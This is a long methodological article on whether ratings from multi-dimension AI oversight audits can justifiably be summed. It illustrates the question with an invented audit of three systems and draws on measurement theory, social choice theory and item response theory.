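# Combining audit scores across dimensions: when a total is justified and when to report a profile

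## What an audit score is and what adding scores assumes

In an audit of an AI system, an examiner compares evidence about the system, and about the people who run it, with a written standard. Audits of safety or human oversight usually cover several things. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines human oversight of automated decisions as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. An operator may be able to see everything the system does but have no way to stop it. Auditors therefore rate several aspects of safety or oversight separately, called dimensions, each on a short scale of ordered levels such as 0 to 4 or F to A.

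A profile is the full set of ratings, shown side by side. A total is a single number made by adding or averaging those ratings, with or without weights. Whether a total supports a conclusion such as "system A has better oversight than system B" depends on what the individual ratings represent.

### From evidence to a level

A rubric links evidence to levels by describing in writing what each level requires. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes one for the policies in which AI developers set out how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. A policy earns a C on a criterion if it satisfies the core aspects but leaves notable room for improvement, and a D if it satisfies the criterion only partially and leaves major room for improvement. Graders have to decide whether the room for improvement is "notable" or "major", and the authors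 concede that neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart.

Other rubrics also specify what counts as evidence. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), on AI built into the operating systems of personal devices, allows at most a 1 for a policy statement without evidence from an actual task. A configured control can support a 2. A 3 requires an enforced control, protected audit records, tests that try to break the rule, and evidence that the control survives software updates. The score therefore reflects both how good a control is and how well it has been proved, so an excellent but undocumented safeguard scores low.

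An audit score sometimes starts from a measurement. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) traces one risk, the leaking of personal data, through the procedure of the auditing firm Eticas. The example uses published benchmark results for an old model, GPT-4-0314. The testers placed e-mail addresses in the model's input and counted how often the addresses appeared in its output. The leak rate was 0% when the input included no example of a leak, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. Eticas uses fixed bands to convert such rates into severities from 0 to 5, which gives severities of 1, 4 and 5 here. The bands are a judgement about the measured rates, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe them as a first calibration that they expect to refine.

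### Why people want a total

A profile of five ratings leaves readers to combine the ratings themselves, and many would rather have that done for them. A buyer with three bids must choose one, a regulator may want a threshold below which a system stays off the market, and a newspaper has room for one figure. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* deals with totals meant to compare and rank countries. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (2022) quotes an earlier OECD text on the appeal of such totals, which is that they pack a lot of information into "easily understood formats for a general audience".

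Alaga and colleagues expect that public grades for AI safety policies could push companies to compete on safety, inform public debate, and give regulators practice in a task they may one day be legally required to do. Their sample table gives each of five imaginary policies seven letter grades but no total, so they evidently don't think those goals require one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compute a weighted average, partly so that outsiders can follow progress over time. Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%, although each company leads the other on two of the four dimensions.

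### An invented audit of three systems

In this invented audit, three AI systems, A, B and C, each work under a human overseer, and an auditor has rated that oversight from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. Information is what the overseer can see of the system's behaviour. Competence is the overseer's ability to recognise an error. Authority to stop is the power to halt the system. Time to act is the interval between a faulty output and its effect. Record keeping covers the records needed to reconstruct events later.

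Staff can have more or less authority to stop a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example oversight plan for a system that evaluates applicants. In that plan, the staff who watch the system in real time may ignore its evaluation and judge an applicant themselves, but two other layers of staff hold the power to stop the evaluation module. A rubric for this dimension of the invented audit could read as follows.

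| Level | Authority to stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | The overseer has no say over the system |
| 1 | The overseer may report a problem, and somebody else decides |
| 2 | The overseer may set aside a single output |
| 3 | The overseer may stop the system if a colleague agrees |
| 4 | The overseer may stop the system alone and at once |

The auditor's ratings, with their plain sum in the last column, are these.

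| System | Information | Competence | Authority to stop | Time to act | Record keeping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

A has the highest total. Its overseer sees everything, understands it and has ample time, but can only report the problem to somebody else.

Comparing B with C in the table requires no sum, because B's rating is at least as high as C's on every dimension and higher on Information and Time to act. B therefore dominates C, and anyone who accepts the five ratings and wants more of each dimension has to prefer B. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is ahead on three dimensions and B is ahead on Authority to stop. Neither A nor C dominates the other either, so two of the three comparisons in the ranking rest on the addition alone.

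### Four kinds of scale

What we can conclude from a sum of scores depends on the kind of scale the scores are on. The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British scientific committee had spent most of the 1930s debating whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and had failed to agree on what measurement is. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely one can change the numbers without losing the information they record.

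On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as names, like the numbers on football shirts. Two players could swap shirts and the numbers would identify them just as well. An ordinal scale adds order. In Stevens's classic example, the hardness of minerals, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the size of the gap between two numbers carries no information. Replacing the numbers with others in the same order, which is called relabelling, therefore loses nothing.

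An interval scale also has equal steps. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as ten, because the zero is a convention and the ratio changes with the unit. A ratio scale has a true zero as well. Four kilograms is twice as much as two kilograms, and this remains true in pounds.

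Stevens holds that averages require an interval or ratio scale. He also gives a quick test: a scale is not an interval scale if its numbers would serve their purpose equally well when squared. Squaring the invented rubric's levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. An auditor could print those numbers beside the same five descriptions and rate every system exactly as before, so the ratings are ordinal.

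Adding audit scores does not by itself make the differences between totals comparable. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table in which Stevens lists raw scores and street numbers as examples of ordinal measurement. If A, B and C have totals of 16, 15 and 13, a reader who trusts that order still has no grounds yet for saying that C trails B by twice as much as B trails A.

### What "A beats B" assumes

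Record keeping cancels out of the comparison, since A and B both have a 3. On the other dimensions A gains one step on Information, one on Competence and one on Time to act, and loses two on Authority to stop. Write Inf(4) for what level 4 on Information contributes to good oversight, and likewise for the others. Then A beats B only if

[Inf(4) − Inf(3)] + [Comp(4) − Comp(3)] + [Time(4) − Time(3)] > Auth(3) − Auth(1).

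The plain sum puts a 1 in each bracket on the left, for a total of 3, which is more than the 2 on the right. Those figures depend on three assumptions.

**Adding scores assumes that the steps within a dimension are equal.** In the figure 2 on the right, the move from reporting a problem to setting aside one output counts as one unit, and the move from there to stopping the whole system counts as another. The rubric gives no reason to think these moves are equal. In published rubrics the steps often look unequal. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026), which also uses levels from 0 to 4, gives an example in which the answer is to release some data and the scenario calls for a condition for reopening the matter. The answer earns a 4 if it states the condition and a 3 if it doesn't. The step from 0 to 1 is the difference between ignoring a consideration and mentioning it without letting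 it affect the decision. In the Eticas example, the three steps from severity 1 to severity 4 span 51 percentage points of leak rate, and the single step from 4 to 5 spans 33. Those steps might still be equal in harm, but that would need evidence.

Uneven numbers do not solve the problem by themselves. Stelling and colleagues number their seven levels 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, with smaller steps at the ends because they think raters need finer distinctions there, for instance between no mention of a practice and a bare mention. That is a sensible reason to have more levels near the ends, but it isn't evidence that a bare mention delivers a tenth of what full compliance would.

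**Steps on different dimensions are comparable.** The left side of the inequality adds a step of Information to a step of Competence and a step of Time to act, as if all three were in the same unit. But a 4 only means "the top of this rubric", and whoever wrote the rubrics decided how hard each top is to reach. Galdon Clavell and colleagues faced this problem within a single risk. They assign the highest severity from a leak rate of 60% when the model repeats data that a user has just entered, but from 30% when it reproduces personal data memorised in training, because the user is then unaware of the exposure. They aligned the two scales by deliberate judgement. A plain sum assumes that all five dimensions of the invented audit have been aligned in this way, but nobody has done so.

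Even an average that auditors call unweighted sets a fixed rate of exchange between criteria. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026), an audit of Google Home, Alexa and Siri, rates seven usability criteria and ten privacy principles from 0 to 2 each. It divides the usability points by 14 and the privacy points by 20, then averages the two. One step on a usability criterion therefore adds 1/28 to the final score, while one step on a privacy principle adds 1/40. The usability step counts about 1.4 times as much only because there are more privacy principles than usability criteria.

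Adding scores assumes that strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. This is called compensation, and it is harmless in many decisions. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of renting an apartment, where the criteria range from price and size to layout and décor. A low rent can make up for ugly wallpaper. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* uses the term "classic compensatory MCDA" for methods that score each option on several criteria and combine the scores into one overall rating.

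Oversight is a harder case because the value of one dimension may depend on another. Clearer information helps an overseer who can stop the system a good deal, but it helps one who can only file a report less, and perhaps not at all if the report arrives too late. The inequality above ignores this, since it gives the last step of Information the same value whatever the level of Authority to stop. If that value depends on the other ratings, the scores should not be added, even with better numbers for the levels.

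Some audit rules don't let high ratings make up for a low one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question AI developers on whether they understand the work they have approved, much as examiners do in a thesis defence. The auditors assess five areas, including design, process and the analysis of results, and a single critical gap means a fail, however well the developers answer on the rest. This aggregation rule, meaning a rule that turns several ratings into one result, involves no addition. Under a similar rule, A could fail because of its 1 for Authority to stop.

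### Wrong totals and unjustified totals

None of this proves that A is worse than B. A total is wrong if the conclusion people draw from it is false, for instance if B's overseers prevent more harm than A's. It is unjustified if nobody has given adequate grounds for the assumptions behind it. An unjustified total may still be right, just as an uncalibrated thermometer may show the correct temperature. Stevens wrote that averages of ordinal numbers are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, so the error may be small. He also granted the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it had often led to fruitful results.

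Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, report that statisticians have generally rejected rules that forbid a method because of the data's scale type. They retell Frederic Lord's story about a professor accused of selling first-year students unusually low football numbers. The numbers are only names, but averaging them still gives a statistician a valid test of the accusation, because whether a calculation makes sense depends on the question it is meant to answer.

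The criticism refutes the rule that ordinal ratings may never be added, but it does little to justify the sum of 16. Velleman and Wilkinson point to many cases in which forbidden calculations gave useful results, and the buyer of system A has no such cases to point to. The football average also describes the numbers themselves, while the buyer wants to know about oversight. Whoever issues the total has to show that it is justified. Educational testers already accept this, and their American professional standards, AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)* (2014), call for the basis and rationale of any composite score.

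Once it is clear how far the ranking depends on the numbers chosen for the levels, an issuer can try to meet that burden in three ways. The first is to show that the five ratings all measure the same underlying quantity. Failing that, the issuer can show that the weights come from trade-offs that the people responsible have stated and somebody has tested. The third way is to show that the total predicts an outcome that matters, such as errors caught in time, whatever the dimensions measure. If all three fail, the auditor can still reach a verdict by a rule that doesn't add the ratings, or publish the profile without a total.

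## Does the ranking survive a relabelling of the levels?

To test how much the ranking of A, B and C depends on the numbers 0 to 4, an auditor can relabel the levels with other values, recalculate the totals and see whether the ranking changes. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require re-examining any system, since the ratings themselves stay the same. The table below shows the results for three sets of values, each applied to all five dimensions.

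| Values of levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 400 | 375 | 325 | A, B, C |
| 0, 10, 50, 90, 100 | 400 | 450 | 370 | B, A, C |
| 0, 10, 80, 90, 100 | 400 | 450 | 430 | B, C, A |

The top row multiplies the original numbers by 25, so A leads as before. The middle row lowers level 1 and raises level 3, which puts B ahead by 50 points. On Authority to stop, those values would suit someone who thinks that permission to report a problem is worth little and that needing a colleague's agreement does little harm. In the bottom row, level 2 is worth 80, and C overtakes A as well. The rubric gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

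B stays above C in every row because it dominates C, and any relabelling gives a higher level a higher number. A's lead over the other two, however, can disappear when just one dimension is relabelled. If Authority to stop takes the values 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100, and the other four dimensions keep equal steps of 25, A gets 385 and B gets 390.

### Checking every relabelling at once

Testing a ranking with only a few sets of numbers can make it look more robust than it is. In *Aggregation functions for decision making*, Marichal (2009) gives the example of cities' air quality rated from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent), and points out that the five ratings could equally be 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23, or 1.2, 6.5, 8.7, 205.6 and 750. If we use the first of these alternative sets as the values of levels 0 to 4, systems A, B and C get 91, 75 and 61 points. With the second, they get about 2,462, 1,028 and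 634. A ranks first both times because both sets put a fairly large gap between levels 3 and 4, and only A has any 4s.

The auditor can check the ranking under every relabelling that treats the five dimensions alike by counting, for each level, how many of a system's ratings reach it.

| Number of ratings at | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| level 1 or above | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| level 2 or above | 4 | 5 | 5 |
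| level 3 or above | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| level 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Let level 0 be worth nothing, and let s1, s2, s3 and s4 be the values of the four steps up from it. If N1 is the number of ratings at level 1 or above, N2 the number at level 2 or above, and so on, then

total = s1·N1 + s2·N2 + s3·N3 + s4·N4.

One system therefore stays ahead of another under every common relabelling if none of its counts is lower and at least one is higher. If each system is ahead on some count, some relabelling will reverse their order. B passes this test against C. A has lower counts than B at levels 2 and 3 and a higher one at level 4, and its lead is

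A − B = 3·s4 − s2 − s3.

So A wins only if the step from level 3 to level 4 is worth more than a third of the move from level 1 to level 3. Equal steps satisfy this condition, but only narrowly. If level 3 is worth 82 instead of 75, with the other values unchanged, B wins 410 to 407.

### The formal definition

Measurement theorists call a change of numbers that loses no information an admissible transformation. For an ordinal scale, this is any strictly increasing function φ, so φ(x) < φ(y) whenever x < y. A conclusion is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no admissible transformation can change whether it is true. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) point out in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* that the statement that somebody weighs 1,000 times what they weighed a year ago is meaningful, because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. They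 also mention an objection to the term, that it encourages people to disregard "meaningless" statements that sometimes deserve attention.

Now let F be an aggregation rule, and let x1, …, xn and y1, …, yn be the ratings of two systems on n dimensions. The rule is comparison meaningful on one common ordinal scale if, for every admissible φ,

F(x1, …, xn) < F(y1, …, yn) implies F(φ(x1), …, φ(xn)) < F(φ(y1), …, φ(yn)),

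and if the same holds with "=" in place of "<". Here a single φ relabels all the dimensions. If the scales are independent, each dimension has its own function, φ1 to φn, and the implication has to hold for every combination of them. This is a much harder condition to meet. The sum already fails the easier one, as the three rows of values show.

### Rules that pass on a common scale

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) collects what mathematicians have proved about the rules that do pass. Its main result for a common scale needs two further conditions. First, if all the ratings are equal, the rule must return that rating. Second, either the rule is continuous, so that small changes in the ratings never make the result jump, or a higher rating never lowers the result and the scale has no fixed end points. Under these conditions,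 the comparison-meaningful rules are exactly those that combine the ratings using only minimums and maximums.

Any such rule can take the same form. It picks some groups of dimensions, finds the lowest rating in each group, and returns the highest of these:

F(x) = max over the chosen groups S of (min of xi for i in S).

For example, an auditor might reason that an overseer needs the authority to stop the system and also either good information or high competence. The groups are then Authority with Information and Authority with Competence. Under this rule, A scores 1, and B and C each score 3.

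If the rule must also treat all dimensions alike, the only options left are the order statistics. An order statistic is the rating at a given position when the ratings are sorted by size, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the middle one.

| Order statistic | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (minimum) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second lowest | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle (median) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second highest | 4 | 3 | 3 |
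| Highest (maximum) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The ranking in each row survives every common relabelling, but the rankings differ. The minimum puts B first, the median puts A first, and the second-lowest rating ties A and B, so someone still has to decide how much a weak dimension should count. The median is a poor choice if weaknesses matter a lot, since A would keep its median of 4 even if its ratings for Authority to stop and Record keeping both fell to 0. The median also ties B and C, although B dominates C.

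The condition that a higher rating never lowers the result excludes some rules that pass the relabelling test. Few auditors would want to publish a result that gets worse when a system improves. One rule excluded for this reason is the mode, the most frequent rating, with ties going to the lower rating. A system with ratings of 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0 has a mode of 4. If its fourth rating rises from 1 to 2, there are as many 2s as 4s, and the mode drops to 2.

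### What makes a scale common

Order statistics such as the minimum and median compare ratings across dimensions. Calling A's 1 for Authority to stop its lowest rating assumes that this 1 is worse than its 3 for Record keeping. If the two scales are unrelated, the auditor can renumber the levels of Authority to stop and Record keeping as 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 and leave the other three dimensions at 0 to 4. A's ratings then become 4, 4, 10, 4 and 30, and B's become 3, 3, 30, 3 and 30. A's minimum rises from 1 to 4 while B's stays at 3, so A now ranks above B by minimum. Renumbering Time to act the same way also reverses the ranking by median, which becomes 10 for A and 30 for B.

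Marichal and Mesiar show that when the scales are independent, a comparison-meaningful rule either depends on one dimension alone or gives every system the same result. A rule that treats two or more dimensions alike must therefore give every system the same result. These results again assume that the scales have no fixed end points or that the rule is continuous.

A rubric therefore has a common scale only if level 3 on one dimension is as good as level 3 on any other, and better than level 2 on any other. Using the same digits or adjectives for every dimension doesn't achieve this. One way to get closer is to write general descriptions of the levels first and then apply them to each dimension. The rubric in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* partly does this by tying its levels to kinds of proof. Its ratings are comparable as grades of proof, but a well-proved control on a minor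 matter may still do less for privacy than a half-proved one on a major matter.

The invented rubric for Authority to stop has no such link to the other four. At level 3, the overseer can stop the system if a colleague agrees, but no one has said which state of the records would be equally good. The auditor could ask experienced overseers to compare the five descriptions of level 3 and say whether any is clearly better or worse than the rest. If one is, its rubric needs rewriting. The overseers would have to judge only order, which is easier than judging the size of differences, as adding scores requires.

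There are two ways around the theorems. One works for rubrics whose end points have a fixed meaning, such as when level 0 always means that a safeguard is completely absent. A rule can then treat the end points differently from the other levels. Marichal and Mesiar give an example with three ratings. If the first rating is at the bottom level, so is the result. If the second is at the bottom but the first is not, the result is the third rating. Otherwise, the result is the highest of the three.

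An auditor can also write the rule for one particular rubric. The theorems concern rules that work on any ordinal scale, however many levels it has. For two dimensions without fixed end points, and with the result on the same scale as the ratings, Marichal and Mesiar count only four such rules: the first rating, the second, the lower and the higher. But with two dimensions of five levels each, an auditor could fill in a table of all 25 combinations in 5^25 ways, or about 300 quadrillion. Each entry attaches a verdict to a pair of written descriptions, so relabelling the levels doesn't change it. The auditor has to justify the entries, because the theorems no longer narrow the choice.

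### When averages are meaningful

Averages do pass the test for some kinds of measurement. *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) works out which kinds, for indices that combine several environmental variables. An earlier article, *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (Ebert and Welsch, 2003), gives a simple example of what can go wrong. On 15 May it is 20°C in Berlin and 81.5°F in New York, and on 1 June it is 30°C in Berlin and 64.4°F in New York. Averaging the raw figures gives 50.75 and then 47.2, so the two cities seem to have become cooler on average. With both in Celsius, the averages are 23.75 and 24, so they have become slightly warmer.

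The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by the number of ratings, is meaningful if the variables share a unit. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* restates the condition from the 2004 paper. Each variable must have an interval scale, and its zero may move independently of the others, but any change of unit must apply to all of them. For an audit, this means that the steps within a dimension have a definite size and that these sizes are comparable across dimensions, which are two of the assumptions behind the comparison of A with B. JRC's *Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides on composite indicators from the European Commission's research centre, also requires interval-level variables for a meaningful average.

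The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. It is meaningful for positive quantities on ratio scales, even if each has its own unit. Welsch uses Dutch data on two kinds of pollution from 1980 and 1985. Acidification fell from 210 to 200 in its own unit, while the load of plant nutrients, in kilotons of phosphorus, rose from 306 to 310. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255. But a kiloton of phosphorus has about the same effect as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so the nutrient load could equally be expressed in kilotons of nitrogen, as 3,060 and 3,100. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit, from 253.5 to 249.0 with phosphorus and from 801.6 to 787.4 with nitrogen.

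People sometimes recommend the geometric mean because it allows less compensation than the sum, and Welsch calls it relatively prudent. With the original levels, it ranks B first at 3.00, ahead of A at 2.86 and C at 2.55. But this ranking is no safer than the sum's, because the levels are not quantities on a ratio scale. If the levels are relabelled 0, 10, 80, 90 and 100, the geometric means become 62 for A, 90 for B and 86 for C, so A and C swap places.

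When no index is meaningful, Welsch suggests computing many indices and reporting how often each conclusion holds. For the sum in the invented audit, suppose the step values are drawn at random, with every division of 100 points among the four steps equally likely. The ranking is then A, B, C in 56% of cases, B, A, C in 31% and B, C, A in 13%. A's lead is fragile, but B ranks above C in all three orderings. The 56% isn't the probability that A has the best oversight, because nothing in the audit supports this way of drawing the step values over another.

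### Dimensions as voters

If the scales are independent, each dimension supplies only a ranking of the systems, much as a voter ranks candidates. Combining such rankings is the subject of social choice theory, and its best-known result is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. In the terms of an audit, it concerns any rule that turns the rankings on two or more dimensions into an overall ranking of three or more systems. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

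- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent overall ranking.
- If every dimension puts one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two systems depends only on how the dimensions rank those two, and a third system makes no difference.
- No single dimension always gets its way.

The theorem doesn't apply to adding scores, because a sum uses how far apart the ratings are as well as their rankings. This requires the assumptions about steps. The theorem doesn't apply to the minimum either, because taking the minimum compares levels across dimensions, which requires a common scale.

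The natural rule for bare rankings is majority voting between pairs of systems. A beats B on three dimensions to one, with a tie on Record keeping. A beats C by the same margin, and B beats C by two to none. No relabelling can change these results, even if each dimension is relabelled differently. This does not contradict the theorem about independent scales, because that theorem concerns rules that give each system its own result, and majority voting only compares pairs. The weakness of majority voting is that one system may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

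In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such circles in MMLU, a well-known test of language models made up of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their data cover 23 older models. They treated each metric, such as accuracy or running time, as a voter. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5, which was more accurate than GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-4 the slowest. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers and Qwen1.5 the longest. By two metrics to one, GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Searching through sets of three metrics, they found such a circle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

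Averaging each model's ranks avoids circular rankings but breaks the condition that a third system should not change the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2 moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, although neither model's results had changed. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects. Welsch notes that the condition matters little if the list of things to rank never changes. It is therefore necessary for a scorecard that adds companies every year, but not for a buyer's one-time comparison of three bids.

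Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, but real rankings may be more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns under which majority voting meets all the other conditions. In a single-peaked pattern, the models can be placed in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In a group-separable pattern, any set of three or more models can be split into two parts so that each metric ranks one part entirely above the other, though metrics may differ on which part is higher. Majority voting needs an odd number of metrics to meet the conditions in these two patterns. In the third pattern, near-agreement, any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

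How often these patterns occur depends on how similar the metrics are. With three measures of accuracy, 99.98% of the sets of rankings were single-peaked. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 39.79% were, though majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 80.84% of cases. In another collection, OpenML, only four of the 80 datasets fitted any of the patterns, although 40 had a consistent majority ranking. Where no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues advise looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they advise looking for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, which can serve as a shortlist.

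The invented audit fits the single-peaked pattern. With three systems, the pattern holds if one of them never comes last on any dimension, and B never does if ties are broken alphabetically. Majority voting therefore gives a consistent ranking, with A first. But it ignores how badly a system loses on a dimension. A scores 1 for Authority to stop and loses one vote to B, and it would also have lost just one vote with a score of 2. Because the ranking ignores this difference, it doesn't help a buyer who worries that an overseer couldn't stop the system.

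### The dispute over permissible statistics

The argument so far assumes that scale types should restrict what people calculate. *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) makes the classic case against this with a story. The football numbers in a professor's vending machine average 54.3, and the 1,600 sold to the first-year team average 50.3. That gap is ten times the standard error for a random sample of that size, so a statistician concludes that the team's numbers were probably not a random draw. The professor protests that nobody may add or multiply football numbers. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

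Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that the story is not a counterexample to Stevens. The statistician draws a conclusion about the machine rather than the players, namely that it was not in its original state when it issued the team's numbers. They argue that the average number a machine issues measures its bias on an interval scale, so the statistician may take a mean even by Stevens's rules.

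The same distinction applies to audits. Suppose an auditing firm randomly assigns a few hundred systems to two auditors, and one auditor's ratings average 3.1 while the other's average 2.4. The firm can reasonably conclude that the two auditors rate differently, just as the statistician concluded that something was wrong with the machine. That conclusion is about where the numbers come from, whereas "A has better oversight than B" is a claim about the systems.

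Zand Scholten and Borsboom report two more practical objections. Velleman and Wilkinson argued that real data do not always fall neatly into Stevens's types, and researchers in the 1960s argued that forbidden calculations usually agree with the permitted ones. Both objections have some force. An auditor often knows more than the order of the levels, and that knowledge rules out some relabellings. A ranking by sums may well be robust too, as B's lead over C is.

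The test is still necessary despite both objections, because only the test shows whether a particular ranking is robust. It also shows which knowledge would help. An auditor could defend A's lead over B on a common scale without a value for every level, by showing that the step from level 3 to level 4 is worth more than a third of the move from level 1 to level 3. If level 4 is only a refinement of level 3, the lead disappears.

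## Do the dimensions measure one thing?

An auditor who can't defend particular values for the levels may still be able to justify adding the ratings by showing that all five reflect one underlying quantity. Test makers use this argument for arithmetic ability, which nobody can observe directly. If the answers to forty arithmetic problems all depend on that one ability, the number of correct answers is evidence of it. Psychologists use the term "latent variable" for an unobserved quantity that makes ratings rise and fall together. If the quality of oversight is a latent variable, the five ratings in the invented audit are rough measurements of it, and adding them cancels some of their errors.

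### Effects of a cause or parts of a whole

Ratings are reflective if they are effects of a common cause, as when a fever raises the readings of thermometers under the tongue and in the ear. Ratings are formative if they are parts that make up a whole. A household's wealth, for example, consists of its savings, house and car, and does not cause them. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, note that the formula for a sum looks formative because the scores produce the total, although researchers who add up test items usually have a common cause in mind.

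Reflective ratings should correlate with each other, but formative ratings need not. Leaving out a reflective rating only makes the total somewhat less precise, while leaving out a formative one changes what the total measures.

Oversight looks formative. Suppose the company behind system A gives its overseer a stop button, so that Authority to stop rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes. Most people would say the oversight has improved. On the reflective reading it hasn't, because only one rating changed and the common cause behind the ratings stayed the same.

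A company that takes oversight seriously probably trains its overseers, keeps good records and lets them stop the system, so all five ratings would tend to rise together. That could support the reflective reading, but the total would then measure the company's diligence. A buyer wants to know whether this overseer can prevent harm from this system, and even a diligent company can leave out the stop button.

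*Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) recounts Borsboom's earlier view that a sum measures an attribute only if the attribute is a common cause of the item scores. A formative total therefore needs another justification. Someone has to decide how much each part should count, and correlations between the parts cannot determine this.

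### The Rasch model

If the ratings are reflective, the strongest case for a plain sum comes from a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. In its simplest version, a system either passes or fails each of several checks. The probability that it passes check j is

P(pass j) = exp(θ − δj) / (1 + exp(θ − δj)),

where θ is the quality of the system and δj the difficulty of the check. A system whose quality equals the difficulty passes half the time. One unit more quality raises the probability to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

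Now suppose that a system passes exactly one of two checks. The probability that it passes check 1 and fails check 2, divided by the probability of the reverse, is

exp(θ − δ1) / exp(θ − δ2) = exp(δ2 − δ1).

The quality θ has cancelled out, so once we know that the system passed one of the two checks, learning which one tells us nothing more about its quality. The same cancellation works for any number of checks. The number passed therefore contains all the information the results hold about θ, and statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic. Sijtsma and colleagues report that the converse also holds, so Rasch's formula follows from assuming that the number passed is sufficient, along with a few milder conditions.

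The cancellation depends on every check separating good systems from bad ones equally sharply. A more flexible model multiplies θ − δj by a number aj, called the discrimination, which is large for a sharp check. The ratio above then becomes

exp((a1 − a2)θ + a2δ2 − a1δ1).

When a1 and a2 differ, θ stays in the formula, so it matters which check the system passed, and a plain sum discards that information.

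For levels from 0 to 4, extended versions of the Rasch model treat a rating of 3 as three steps passed, each with its own difficulty. The sum of the ratings is then the total number of steps passed, and it is again a sufficient statistic. This would answer the relabelling objection, because the numbers 0 to 4 would count steps, which don't have to be equally difficult. A sum based on 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 would lose information.

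An auditor can claim this advantage only if the ratings fit the model. A and C illustrate a misfit. A has the higher total, but on Authority to stop it A scores 1 and C scores 3. If A's quality is one unit above C's, the model makes this result exp(2), or about 7.4, times less likely than A scoring 3 and C scoring 1. One such surprise among fifteen ratings may be chance, but an auditor who kept finding them would have to give up the model.

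Real data often fail the test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the responses of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks (standard collections of test prompts). The data were inconsistent with equal discrimination on all eight, and the most discriminating prompts in each benchmark were roughly ten times as discriminating as the least. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) drops the Rasch model for the same reason.

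### When a sum gives only the order

A total can still put systems in order under weaker conditions, which the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken developed into a method for building scales. There are three of them:

- One latent variable drives all the ratings.
- A system with more of it is never less likely to reach a given level on any dimension.
- Among systems of equal quality, a high rating on one dimension doesn't make a high rating on another more likely.

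Sijtsma and colleagues explain what follows for pass-or-fail items. Take all the systems with one total and all those with a higher total. For any level of quality t, the share of systems above t is at least as large in the group with the higher total:

P(θ > t | total = x) ≤ P(θ > t | total = y) whenever x < y.

The curves linking quality to success can have any shape, as long as they never fall. The totals rank the groups but don't show how far apart the groups are.

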